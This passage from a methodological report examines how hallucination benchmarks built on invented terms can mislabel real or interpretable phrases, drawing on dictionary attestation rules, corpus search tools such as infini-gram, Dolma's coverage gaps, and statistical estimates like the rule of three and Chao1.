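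Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* said the failure occurred because Google assumed the question was about an established phrase. In *Hallucinated proverbs*, the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2025) quoted a similar complaint from Wired, that the overviews "confirm that your gibberish is a real saying" and explain where it came from.

Orland, writing for Ars Technica, partly defended the overviews. He compared the question to one from a child. An adult would first say they had never heard the phrase but, if the child insisted, would try to work out a meaning from "lick", "badger" and similar sayings. By that standard, he thought the badger explanation was "not half bad", but he disliked its confident tone. In his own tests, he found one answer that expressed proper doubt, in which Google said that "when you see a tortoise, spin in a circle" was not a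 standard expression before suggesting what it might mean.

The defence works for the interpretation but not for the rest of the answer. "You can't fool someone twice" is a reasonable reading of the badger phrase, but the claim that people use the phrase as a saying was false. Badger baiting was real, but it can't be the origin of a saying that didn't exist. Other overviews gave wrong sources, including one that placed "a dog never dances before sunset" in the film *Before Sunrise*. A grader who gives the whole answer a single mark can't separate a sensible interpretation from a made-up source.

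Graders can also be too quick to assume that everything in such an answer is false. Orland suspected that badger baiting was a hallucination until he looked it up. He also described a Greek myth in which Zeus takes the form of a golden shower as an invention, and had to correct his article when readers pointed out that this is the myth of Danaë.

Wiktionary's page on idioms defines proverbs as statements of wisdom whose meaning can be worked out from their parts. On this definition, working out the meaning of an unfamiliar proverb is not a mistake. But a reader can't tell from the words whether anyone uses the proverb, so testers could ask about that separately.

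*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, asks models directly whether fake expressions are genuine. Most models scored almost perfectly when asked "Is this real?" but much worse when asked "Is this fake?". A model that tends to say "no" to everything would produce this pattern, because "no" is the right answer to the first question and the wrong answer to the second. The high scores on "Is this real?" are therefore weak evidence that the models recognised the fakes.

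### Explaining a compound from its parts

Technical compounds raise the same problem. The PhantomBench term "levamisole dermatitis" matches the skin lesions found in users of adulterated cocaine, but its obvious interpretation, dermatitis caused by levamisole, is also medically correct. *Ergamisol Side Effects*, a Drugs.com page about levamisole tablets, lists dermatitis as a side effect in 8% of cases. In *IgE-Mediated Reaction to Levamisole*, Garzon-Siatoya, Carrillo-Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a 70-year-old man who developed a rash within ten days of starting the drug, and they note that reports on its toxicity include dermatitis among the adverse reactions.

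PhantomBench nevertheless counts the obvious interpretation as a hallucination unless the model presents it as a guess. Other researchers count such interpretations as successes. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to paraphrase new or rare compounds. A good answer for "chocolate crocodile" was "a crocodile-shaped chocolate". GPT-3 did better than people at this task.

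Dictionary-makers have a useful test for deciding which phrases need their own entry. Under Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion, an expression is idiomatic if its full meaning is hard to derive from its separate parts. "Red herring" qualifies, but "this is a door" does not. "Fried egg" qualifies because it means an egg fried in a particular way, and people don't generally use it for scrambled eggs, which may also be fried.

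Read plainly, "levamisole dermatitis" means only what its parts mean. A dictionary could leave it out for that reason even though the condition is real, so its absence would not show that the condition doesn't exist. If doctors used the phrase only for the lesions on cocaine users' ear lobes, it would have a narrower meaning than its parts, as "fried egg" does, and a model could learn that meaning only from evidence of how doctors use the phrase. It seems fair to accept an explanation that stays within the meaning of the parts, and to count unsupported details, such as a discoverer or a distinctive set of symptoms, as hallucinations.

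The boundary is not sharp. Wiktionary's page on idioms that survived RFD (requests for deletion) lists further tests that contributors have proposed, but only as guides open to interpretation. The parts of a compound also don't always show how they are related. "Hemophilia lymphoma", another PhantomBench term, combines a bleeding disorder with a cancer without indicating how they are linked. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" combines the flow of urine with the narrowing of an artery in the neck, so a model has to make up a connection to explain it. "Clutterine" looks like a drug name but doesn't indicate what the drug would do.

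If models are partly just interpreting compounds, they should "hallucinate" more on phrases with meaningful parts than on opaque words, and the difference should be larger for questions about meaning than for questions about dates. Jung and Gonen's results for each source list allow a rough check. One list produced disease phrases such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and the published examples from another are single words such as "Clutterine". The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

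| Model | Meaning, disease phrases | Meaning, single words | Date, disease phrases | Date, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 24.2 | 42.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.9 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.9 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.6 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 73.8 |

All six models did worse on the disease phrases when asked about meaning. When they were asked about dates, the gap was smaller in four models and reversed in the two Gemma models. The lists differ in subject, and developers may train models to be more careful about medicines, but that caution should affect questions about dates too. Some of the measured hallucination on invented phrases is therefore probably ordinary interpretation. Testers who ask what a term means could reduce this problem by leaving out phrases whose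 parts already answer the question.

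## How dictionary-makers decide that a word exists

Whether "levamisole dermatitis" has a meaning of its own depends on how doctors use the phrase. Dictionary-makers answer this kind of question by collecting passages that use a word and recording the author and date of each. They call this evidence *attestation*. They have had to decide how many passages are enough and which ones don't count. Anyone who searches for an invented name and gets a few hits has to make the same decisions.

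### The rules of three dictionaries

The Oxford English Dictionary (OED) traces the history of some 600,000 words through dated quotations. In Bailey's *From aardvark to woke* (2022), the lexicographer Fiona McPherson explains that there is "no magic number" of examples and that editors look for "breadth and depth". An OED editor interviewed in Spotlight's *Which words?* (2025) wanted evidence from a variety of independent sources, typically covering at least five to ten years. Some years earlier, the editor of new words said in VICE's *Why the Oxford English Dictionary Declared 'YOLO' and 'Clickbait' to Be Words* that ten years was the norm, though five was acceptable in some cases. The OED itself requires "sufficiently sustained and widespread use", as quoted on Wiktionary's *Oxford English Dictionary* page. Editors put words that fall short on a watch list.

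The American publisher Merriam-Webster looks for evidence that a word is in frequent, widespread and meaningful use, according to its *How does a word get into the dictionary*. Its editors read published text for an hour or two a day and file each interesting word with its context and source. Merriam-Webster says this collection has 15.7 million examples. Editors may reject a word for a general dictionary if all the examples come from one source or from specialist publications. A large unabridged dictionary has room for rarer words. A technical term can therefore be missing from a general dictionary even though specialists use it every week.

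Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, has the most explicit rule. It counts a word as attested if the word is clearly in widespread use, or if contributors can find at least three independent uses that convey its meaning, in durably archived media, spanning at least a year. An older Oxford rule of thumb, which Tes quotes, was five appearances in five printed sources over five years. Wiktionary's less strict requirement suits its aim of covering "all words in all languages". Its rule is also the easiest for a tester to adopt, because it relies less on an experienced editor's judgement.

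### What each condition rules out

The condition about meaning separates *use* from *mention*. The sentence "The word 'foo' has three letters" mentions "foo" without using it to tell the reader anything else. Wiktionary doesn't count such comments, raw word lists, standalone definitions or sentences made up to illustrate a word. A passage that defines a word can still qualify if it also uses the word. Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion give the example of a report on a sailing race in which the crew "raised the jib (a small sail forward of the mainsail)", which explains "jib" while using it to describe what the crew did.

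The OED is stricter about explanations, and doesn't consider a word ready if writers always stop to explain it. According to Pleming, in *'YOLO', 'mansplain', 'clickbait'*, people must use the word "unselfconsciously", expecting readers to understand it. Merriam-Webster leaves out the word famous for being the longest in the dictionary, because people only cite it as an example of a long word.

Repeated use is not enough if users don't agree on a word's meaning. TribLive reports that Merriam-Webster had not yet added the popular word "yeet" because its meaning was unclear. Old dictionaries define "ablocate" as "to let out for hire", but a note in Wiktionary's *English dictionary-only terms* describes three uses that don't resemble each other. Only one fits the definition, and another seems to be a slip for "advocate". A search program would find three hits, but together they are not evidence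 for one word.

Requiring uses to be independent prevents double counting. Wiktionary generally treats two uses as independent if they are in different sentences by different people, so a near-verbatim quotation or a second text by the same author doesn't count as another use. Three people who each choose a word probably expect others to know it, while one person who uses it three times may just like it.

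For brand names, Wiktionary also excludes sources with an economic interest in the brand, and any text that identifies the product. These rules are meant to admit only brands that have become part of ordinary vocabulary, so a company can't get its brand into the dictionary by advertising it. A tester who has invented a printer brand needs to count these sources, because an advertisement for a real printer of that name is excellent evidence that the brand exists.

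The one-year minimum filters out words that people use only briefly, though Wiktionary's contributors admit that its length is "somewhat arbitrary". Sources must be durable so that later readers can check the evidence. Books and magazines qualify, as do messages posted up to 21 February 2024 on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Other online sources can count if editors agree to accept them after at least two weeks of discussion.

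Lexicographers miss a lot of speech because they insist on durable written sources. An OED editor could trace "bucket list" only to 2006, although people remember the phrase from their teens. Another editor, Danica Salazar, who is from the Philippines, knew that people there say "very traffic" when the roads are busy, but could find no written example. Bailey recounts that when the OED began to accept tweets as evidence, a search turned up hundreds of examples in one day.

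### Exceptions for new words, small communities and fiction

Lexicographers sometimes waive the waiting period. Merriam-Webster added "covid-19" after 34 days, according to TribLive, and its previous record was two years, for "AIDS". The OED took four months to add "Covid-19". Wiktionary has a general exception for "hot words", whose known durable sources all date from the last two years. Those sources don't have to span a year, but the words must meet all the other conditions. The exemption ends when the earliest source is two years old. For example, a word that first appeared in a book on 1 July 2023 was exempt until 1 July 2025.

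The OED also accepts less evidence from small communities. Bermuda has about 65,000 people, so the OED's editors did not expect to find "greeze", a large and satisfying meal, as often as a British or American word. For living languages poorly documented on the internet, Wiktionary can accept a single use, or a single mention in a source its editors have approved. The same reasoning applies to specialist fields. If only forty doctors treat a skin disease, its name may appear in print only a handful of times, and a tester who waited for widespread use before dropping the name would leave a real term among the invented ones.

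Wiktionary's main dictionary can include a term from a fictional universe only if three citations are independent of that universe, and all the Harry Potter books together count as one work. Terms that don't meet this requirement can go only in an appendix. Oxford Dictionaries' *How do you decide if new words should enter the dictionary?* lists "hobbit" among the invented words that have become an established part of English.

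Testers should drop an invented name that appears in a novel, even if the name would not qualify for a dictionary. Suppose a test asks about an invented café in Lisbon, and a novel includes a café of that name. The café still doesn't exist, but a model trained on the novel could base its description on the book. That answer may confuse fiction with fact, but it isn't a hallucination.

### Ghost words

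The best-known failure of these rules is "dord". Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* explains that in 1931 a chemistry consultant sent in a slip for "D or d", an abbreviation for density. Editors normally left spaces between the letters of a new headword so that they could mark stress and syllables. Someone misread "D or d" as a headword with one space missing, and "dord" went into the 1934 edition with the meaning "density". An editor spotted the error in 1939, but the publisher didn't correct it until 1947. Editors should have rejected the entry at the start because their files contained no example of anyone using the word.

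Lexicographers call such a word a *ghost word*. Wiktionary's *English dictionary-only terms* lists "dord", which still has no known uses, alongside many words that appear in at least two general dictionaries but have two or fewer known uses. Many are Latin words with English endings, such as "argentanginy", which means being bribed to keep quiet. A word like this can appear in several dictionaries because later compilers copy earlier ones. Wiktionary therefore tells its contributors to cite people using a word, because a dictionary entry doesn't prove that anyone does.

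Being properly formed also isn't enough to get a word into a dictionary. "Argentanginy" is properly formed, as are many of the terms that Jung and Gonen's program produced for PhantomBench. An editor at the dictionary publisher Chambers told World Wide Words that they do not include words "just because they are etymologically plausible".

A ghost word can even have a quotation to support it. In 1885, the OED's editors added "astirbroad" from a seventeenth-century book. An editor revising the entry in 2019 found that the typesetter had inserted the word "stir" into the middle of "abroad". The entry remains because the OED never removes entries. Wiktionary excludes typing and typesetting errors, however often they occur, because the author never meant to write them.

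### A word planted on purpose

Some publishers have added fake entries to catch people who copy their work. One encyclopedia included an invented photographer, Lillian Mountweazel. An editor quoted in Language Hat's *Esquivalience or releasing giant turtles* explained that anyone who copied the entry would give themselves away.

In 2001, the New Oxford American Dictionary planted a fake word, "esquivalience", which it defined as "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities". Word leaked in 2005 that the dictionary contained a fake beginning with "e". Curzan (2014) recounts in *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"* that the New Yorker writer Henry Alford went through all 3,128 "E" entries and consulted six lexicographers to find it. By then or soon after, the trap had caught Dictionary.com, which listed the word without attribution and later removed it. A tester who looked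 it up in both would have found two dictionaries that agreed, but no evidence that anyone used the word.

The editors who invented *esquivalience* as a fake dictionary entry wanted "a word that could not arise in nature", which is close to what test-makers want. But people began to use it after the hoax became public, and it now has an entry in Wiktionary. The three quotations there show how hard it can be to tell using a word from mentioning it. A 2006 New Scientist article discusses the fake entry and reports finding the phrase "esquivalience in the Oval Office" at result 112 of 51,800 on Google, so it both mentions the word and quotes somebody else's use of it. A 2011 book about trying to get words into the dictionary paraphrases the editor who confirmed the hoax, jokingly working the word into the paraphrase. The clearest use is in a 2014 book of curiosities, which accuses a "Mr. Springfield"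 of esquivalience in writing his town's motto.

A strict reader might accept only the 2014 quotation, and the word would then fail the three-use test. Wiktionary's contributors accepted all three quotations. The New Scientist search also suggests that a tester can learn little from a count of hits, if it took 112 results to reach a use worth reporting.

### First dates keep moving back

The date a dictionary gives for a word is only that of the earliest use anyone has found. When lexicographers find an earlier one, they call it an *antedating*. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* points out that people usually say a word before they write it, and that most printed texts are still not digitised.

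Williams (2023), in *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*, compared about 96,000 revised OED entries with their 1989 versions to measure how often the date of a word's first recorded use changes. In the early 2000s, revision gave 38–44% of entries an earlier date. That share rose to 66% by mid-2013 and stayed between 62% and 66% over the next decade. Most shifts were small, and in the early years at least 84% were shorter than 50 years. But the dates of 9.8% of all the entries moved back by a century or more, and 0.5% by at least four centuries.

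Williams attributes much of the rise to the arrival of large searchable collections, such as Google Books, and to programs that could search for old spellings and different word endings. The evidence was already in libraries, but nobody could search it efficiently. He estimates that nearly half of the entries that kept their old first date in a revision before 2007 could now have an earlier one. In 2020, he drew on a list of 54,000 possible antedatings of revised entries, which he had compiled with simple automated searches.

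Even experts have given up on a search too early. A reader commenting on The Life of Words' *OED Antedating OED* recalls that in 1986 an OED editor lost hope of documenting "the thin red line", a phrase from the Crimean War. Somebody later found it in The Times of January 1855.

The longest antedatings (discoveries of earlier uses of a word) are often coincidences. The OED's first example of "out-half", a position in rugby, used to date from 1949. Editors then found the word in an Old English text from 936 years earlier, where it means "the outside". Rugby players almost certainly formed the word independently by joining the same two short words. The same thing can happen to a name that a program makes by joining common parts.

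A search can easily miss other uses of a word that has only one known user. *Seward and hapax legomena* (Examining the OED, 2010) lists 44 words and uses that the dictionary's first edition credited only to the poet Anna Seward, who died in 1809. By 2010, editors had revised thirteen of those entries and found other users for four. "Miserism", for example, was used again in 1871 and 2001.

Williams's 60% figure does not apply to invented names, because he studied words that people were already known to use. Such words are likely to have further uses that nobody has found, while most invented names probably have none. His figures do show that experts searching carefully can miss a lot, and that better tools turn up more uses even when the word itself has not changed.

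Testers can also use the date of a use to determine whether an invented name was already in use when the test item was written or came into use later. If it came into use later, results from before that date may still be sound.

### Ten imagined search hits

To see how the conditions work together, take "entermolecule", one of the made-up words in PhantomBench. Suppose a biochemist starts using it for large molecules that act in the gut, and somebody searches for it in late 2028. All the hits below are imaginary.

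| Hit | Does it convey the word's meaning? | Does it count towards Wiktionary's three? |
|---|---|---|
| The test's published list of invented terms | No, it is a word list | No |
| A copy of the list on another website | No | No |
| A newspaper story about the test | No, it discusses the word | No |
| A blog post that quotes a chatbot's false definition | No | No |
| An online glossary with a definition and no example | No, the definition stands alone | No |
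| A scanned book in which "enter molecule B" has lost its first space | No, it is a printing error | No |
| A printed journal article from March 2027: "Each entermolecule crossed the gut wall" | Yes | Yes |
| Another article by the same biochemist | Yes | No, the author is the same |
| A magazine piece that repeats a sentence from the March article | Yes | No, it is a quotation |
| A stranger's nutrition blog from June 2028: "Oats are full of entermolecules" | Yes | Only if editors accept the blog as a source |

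Four of the ten hits convey meaning, but only the March article certainly counts, though the blog might too. Wiktionary would leave the word out. The OED and Merriam-Webster would too, since the evidence is thin, recent and mostly from one specialist. But a model trained on the March article could correctly explain what an entermolecule is, and the test would mark that answer wrong.

### Why testers should act on weaker evidence

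A lexicographer and a tester can look at the same ten hits and reasonably come to different decisions, because their mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that people really use the term. Let *W* be the cost of acting when they don't use it, and *M* the cost of failing to act when they do. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, which means when

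*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

A false dictionary entry can last for decades and spread to other dictionaries, while a real word left out of one edition can be added to the next. If a false entry is nine times as bad as delaying a real word, a lexicographer should add a word only when *p*, the probability that it is real, is above 90%.

For a tester, acting means dropping the candidate. A program can easily make another name, but if a real term stays in the test, correct answers will be marked as errors for as long as the test is in use. If keeping a real term is 50 times as bad as dropping a good candidate, the tester should drop anything with a *p* above 1/51, or about 2%. The ratios of nine and 50 are only illustrations, but the two thresholds are far apart for any plausible ratios. One sincere use, such as the March article, should be enough to remove an item.

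A tester who discards every name with any hit will lose mostly natural-looking names, and the clumsier ones that remain will make models look more reliable than they are. Testers can limit this bias by reading the hits and ignoring those that are not evidence of use, such as the missing space in the scanned book. They can also replace each discarded name with one that looks equally natural.

### Three labels for a candidate

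Testers could record what they find by giving each candidate one of three labels.

| Label | What the search found | What to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Unattested | No use or mention in the named sources, up to a stated date | Keep it |
| Mentioned only | Lists, definitions or discussion of the word, but no use | The "does not exist" label stands, but check whether a model could have read the mentions |
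| Attested | At least one use that conveys meaning, or a real thing with that name | Drop it |

Similarly, James Murray, chief editor of the OED's first edition, marked a word "rare-1" if he knew of one use in context and "rare-0" if he knew of none. A "rare-0" word is roughly one that is only mentioned. But the editors applied their labels inconsistently. Of Seward's 44 words and uses, they marked 20 as coined for a single occasion, 12 as "rare" and four as "rare-1", and left eight unmarked, with no clear pattern. A tester should therefore store the passage behind each label, with its date, so that someone else can check the decision.

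In this report, a tester needs to find only one use to call a word attested, whereas Wiktionary requires three. The evidence also differs for names of things. An entry in an official list of bacterial names proves that the name is established, even though a bare list doesn't show that people use a word.

Once a test's list of invented terms is published online, every "unattested" term on it becomes "mentioned only", even if nobody ever uses the term. "Entermolecule" would have become "mentioned only" when the list appeared, and "attested" when the March article came out.

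Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, counts as attested because the fake papers used the word. A word is attested if it has appeared in writing, whether or not the thing it names is real. A tester should drop the name even though the disease is invented, since a model may have been trained on those papers. Text written by language models is harder to classify, because a chatbot may produce a fluent sentence containing "entermolecule" even if no person has ever used the word.

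## What absence from a corpus proves

If a tester searches a corpus for an invented name and finds nothing, a model trained on that same corpus was probably not trained on the name. The name could still be in use elsewhere if the corpus is only a sample of what people write.

Absence from a corpus is much stronger evidence about a model trained on that corpus. Jung and Gonen tested OLMo 7B, among other models. Its developers trained it on Dolma, the corpus that Jung and Gonen searched for their candidate names, so zero hits in Dolma mean that the exact name was missing from OLMo's pretraining data. But few developers publish their data. Dolma is only a rough guide to whether Gemini 3.6 Flash was trained on text about "levamisole dermatitis", or to whether doctors use the term.

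### How a program searches trillions of words

Reading all 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma v1.7, the version that Jung and Gonen used, for each of their 109,573 candidates would take far too long, so they used infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe the sorted list, known as a suffix array. It has one entry for every token, and the entries follow the order of the text that starts there, much like the words in a dictionary. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted entries would be:

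- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Passages that begin with the same words are next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can count a phrase by finding only the first and last entries that begin with it. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, and about 41 halvings reduce 2.6 trillion entries to one. Liu and colleagues' engine takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. At seven bytes per token, an index of Dolma takes up about 18 terabytes of disk space.

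### What an exact match misses

The count is exact only for the string the tester typed. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of web text, for "olympics gold medalist" and got 838 hits. "Olympic gold medalist", without the first "s", had 95,816. Someone who tried only the first spelling would think the phrase was over a hundred times rarer than it is.

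infini-gram also treats capitals and small letters as different. Jung and Gonen allowed for this by adding up the hits for four versions of each name: as generated, all in lower case, with only the first letter capitalised, and with every word capitalised. They could still miss a name that appears only in a heading printed entirely in capitals.

A search can also miss a name because of how the program divides text into tokens. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, a search finds only matches that begin and end where tokens do, so a search for "a" counts the word but not the letter inside other words. The token that begins a word normally includes the space before it. A name that comes straight after an opening quotation mark or bracket has no such space, so the program may divide it differently and fail to count it. Writers often put a new term in quotation marks when they introduce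 it, so a search could miss the names that testers most need to find. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by indexing the raw text instead of tokens. Its index covers 46 terabytes of text and takes up less than half as much space as the text, although a search can take several seconds.

SoftMatcha 2 can catch some variants. It represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and finds passages whose words are close enough to those in the query, even if a word is missing or added. Yoneda and colleagues used it to search FineWeb-Edu for questions from seven well-known AI tests. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions as present, and the soft search flagged another 36. They read those 36 and judged 29 to be genuine matches. Of these, 18 differed in small ways, such as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with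 different numbers.

Exact matching therefore seems to find most copies of a long passage, but it's less reliable for a name of two or three words, where a single changed letter breaks the match. Soft search would find some of the altered names, but somebody has to read the results, because it also treats "olympics silver medalist" as a close match for "olympics gold medalist". It probably can't help much with a made-up word such as "entermolecule", because it represents words with numbers learned from how people use them, and a made-up word has little or no prior use.

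### What Dolma leaves out

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dolma* how they reduced about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11 for an earlier version of the corpus. They wanted only English, so they dropped web pages that scored below 0.5 on a program that detects English, which removed 61.7% of the web data. This step would have removed a Hong Kong bookshop's website if it was only in Chinese.

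They also removed paragraphs that did not end in a punctuation mark, which marked about 23% of the characters for deletion. This makes sense for training a model, because such paragraphs are often menus and other boilerplate. But festival programmes, product lists and shop directories rarely end their lines with full stops either, so the rule probably deleted many names of the kinds testers invent.

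Coverage of specialist writing is limited too. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* page lists 38.8 million research papers in version 1.7. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, describes the General Index, a database of short phrases from 107 million journal articles. Many of the articles that Dolma lacks are presumably behind paywalls, so a tester with a list of medical terms would do well to search the General Index too.

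Dolma's book collection consists of about 55,600 books from Project Gutenberg, which offers mostly old books that are out of copyright. Soldaini and colleagues avoided Books3, a collection that other developers had used, because of copyright lawsuits. *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011) estimates that the more than 15 million books Google had scanned by 2011 were 12% of all books ever published. By that estimate, Dolma contains less than 0.05% of all published books.

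Dolma's sources also end at different times. Most stop in February or March 2023, but C4, a collection of 250 million web pages, stops in April 2019. Only a collection of mathematical code continues to October 2023. A medical term coined in the summer of 2023 would therefore probably be missing, even though Dolma nominally runs to October. A tester who reports zero hits should state the version of the corpus, the spellings they tried and the dates of the sources relevant to the name.

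### The rule of three

Even if Dolma had none of these gaps and its documents were a random sample of everything people write, a rare name could still get zero hits. Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. In an example from *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a hospital puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors, and none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients can't show that it is zero.

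If each patient independently has a risk *p*, the chance of no events among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when *np* is about 3, which gives

*p* < 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends it to surgeons when *n* is more than 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls it very accurate when *n* is large. For the 100 heart patients, the limit is 3%.

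infini-gram's index of Dolma v1.7 holds 3,403,336,408 documents. Dividing three by this number gives 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a name with no hits should appear in fewer than about one document in 1.1 billion. The Allen Institute's own total is lower, at 2.5 billion documents, which would make the limit about one in 840 million.

Even at such a small fraction, a name could appear on many web pages. Common Crawl, the archive that supplied most of Dolma's web text, has collected more than 250 billion pages since 2007. At the upper limit for Dolma, about 220 of them would contain the name. An empty search therefore doesn't prove that nobody uses the name, and one sincere use would be enough to make a tester drop it.

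If a tester could search all 250 billion pages and found nothing, the limit would fall to 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one page in 83 billion. This limit would apply to the wider body of writing the archive comes from, since the tester would already know that the archive had no hits. In 2025, Xu and colleagues estimated that one large server would take 1,200 days to index the whole archive, about a petabyte of text. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers searches of seven monthly crawls, from January to July 2025, with 2.4 to 3.0 billion documents each. Together they have 18.5 billion documents, but many pages recur from month to month, so using that total as *n* in the rule of three would give too low a limit.

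### Why documents are not independent

The rule of three treats every document as a separate chance to find the name. Repeated pages break that assumption, and so do connections between the people who use a rare term. They often know each other, and sometimes only one person uses the term. Suppose a term appears only on 100 pages of a local history society's website. A crawler that copies the whole site will collect all 100 uses, and one that misses the site will collect none, so the 100 pages provide only one chance to find the term.

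If documents come in groups of *m*, and every document in a group either has the name or lacks it, then *n* documents count as only *n*/*m* independent ones, and the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3*m*/*n*. With groups of 100, Dolma's 3.4 billion documents would count as 34 million, and the limit would be about one in 11 million. Real documents are less alike than this, because pages on the same site share only some of their vocabulary, but their text is still very repetitive. Soldaini and colleagues report that one step in cleaning the web data removed about 70% of paragraphs as duplicates, mostly headers and navigation menus.

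Many documents are also very unlikely to contain a particular name. According to the Allen Institute, about 8% of Dolma's documents are computer code and 15% are from Reddit. A tester who has invented a café in Lisbon learns very little by searching the 207 million code files for its name. A current map of the city's cafés would be better evidence, although it would have far fewer entries.

A larger corpus reduces the uncertainty from chance, but it can't make up for a gap in coverage. If a corpus excludes Chinese pages, a search will never find a name used only in Chinese text, however many English pages the corpus has. The rule of three gives no upper bound on how common the name is in text the corpus leaves out.

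### Estimating how many names the search missed

For a single name, zero hits leave a wide range of possibilities. A tester with thousands of candidates can learn more by looking at how often the search found the others. Jung and Gonen's search of Dolma gave these results:

| Hits in Dolma | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 5,549 |
| 101–1,000 | 6,578 |
| 11–100 | 8,127 |
| 3–10 | 5,450 |
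| 2 | 1,895 |
| 1 | 3,402 |
| 0 | 78,572 |

The 31,001 candidates with at least one hit in Dolma were rejected. Nearly twice as many of these had one hit as had two, so it is unlikely that every name in use had at least one. Some of the 78,572 candidates that passed are probably names that people use but that don't appear in Dolma.

*Good–Turing* reasoning uses the kinds of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a sample has *n* observations and *f*₁ kinds appear in it only once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 20 species appear only once, about one in 50 of the next birds should belong to a species not yet recorded. Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning in their lower bound on errors, which depends on the share of facts that occur once in the training data.

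For the candidates in PhantomBench, *n* is the total number of hits. The table of results implies that *n* is at least 6.4 million, because thousands of candidates had more than 1,000 hits each, so *f*₁/*n* is at most about 0.05%. If a new passage contained one of the candidate names, that name would very probably be in Dolma already. This doesn't help a tester much, because a test gives each name the same weight. A real term that appears in two articles spoils its test item just as much as one that appears in 2,000.

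To estimate the number of missed names, we can use *Chao1*, a formula that ecologists use for the number of species a survey has overlooked. Suppose that every rare name in use has the same expected number of hits, λ, and that hits occur independently. The numbers of names with zero, one and two hits should then be in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The ratio of twos to ones is λ/2. Here it is 1,895/3,402, or 0.557, so λ is about 1.114. The ratio of ones to zeros is λ, so the number of names in use with no hits should be 3,402/1.114. Written with *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the numbers of candidates seen once and twice, the estimate is

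*f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 3,402²/(2 × 1,895) ≈ 3,050.

In practice, some names are rarer than others. This variation can only increase the expected number missed, so the formula gives a lower bound. At least 3,050 of the 78,572 candidates that passed, or 3.9%, would then appear in the kind of text Dolma contains. This estimate is this report's own calculation from counts that Jung and Gonen published.

The estimate depends on what the single and double hits are. Jung and Gonen counted occurrences, so a name that one author used twice on the same page has two hits. If a fifth of the names with two hits were like this, counting them as seen once would raise the estimate to about 4,700, or 6.0%. But some single hits must be accidents, such as printing errors or entries in word lists. If a third of them were, and the names with two hits were all genuine, the estimate would fall to about 1,360, or 1.7%.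 A tester could narrow this range by reading a few hundred of the passages containing these hits.

Chao1 also assumes that each missed name had some chance of appearing in Dolma, so it can't estimate how many candidates are in use only in Chinese or came into use after the corpus ended.

### Comparing three estimates

Jung and Gonen's two later checks, on a sample of 2,260 items, produced figures of a similar size.

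| Method | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chao1 | Names in text like Dolma's that Dolma itself lacks | At least 3.9% |
| Web search | Names that a model with Google Search said exist | 4.6% |
| Rewording | Names with a reworded version in Dolma | 6.9% |

The web-search figure is slightly too low because the model returned an error or an empty answer for 150 of the names. It flagged 4.9% of the names it gave an answer for. The rewording figure is too high because some rewordings named different concepts. If the cases Jung and Gonen inspected are typical, the true figure is about 4.8%.

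The three methods detect different errors, so their similar error rates of 4% or 5% don't confirm one another. A web search can find a festival that began in 2025, while a search for reworded names in Dolma can find only things that people had written about by 2023. About 5% of the labels in the sample would be wrong if these two checks flagged the same names, and more than 9% if they flagged entirely different names. A model with a search engine can also make mistakes, so some of the 104 names it flagged may not exist.

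An average also hides differences between kinds of name. Let π be the share of names of a certain kind that are in use, and let *c* be the chance that a search finds a name that is in use. After an empty search, the probability that a name of this kind is in use is

π(1 − *c*) / (π(1 − *c*) + 1 − π).

The Chao1 estimate implies that about 31% of the candidates were in use and that the Dolma search found at most 91% of those. With these figures rounded to 30% and 90%, a name that the search did not find would have a 4.1% chance of being in use. For a clumsier kind of name, of which only 2% are in use, the chance would be 0.2%. Winkler and colleagues' paper is about using prior information this way when a count is zero.

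By the 2% threshold in the earlier example of a tester's costs, the clumsy name could stay after one empty search, but the more natural one would need a second. If that search also finds 90% of names in use and comes back empty, the chance that the natural name is in use would fall to 0.4%, provided the two searches don't miss the same names. A second source with different gaps, such as the General Index for medical terms, is therefore a better choice than another collection of English web pages.

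### Why a dictionary is a weaker check

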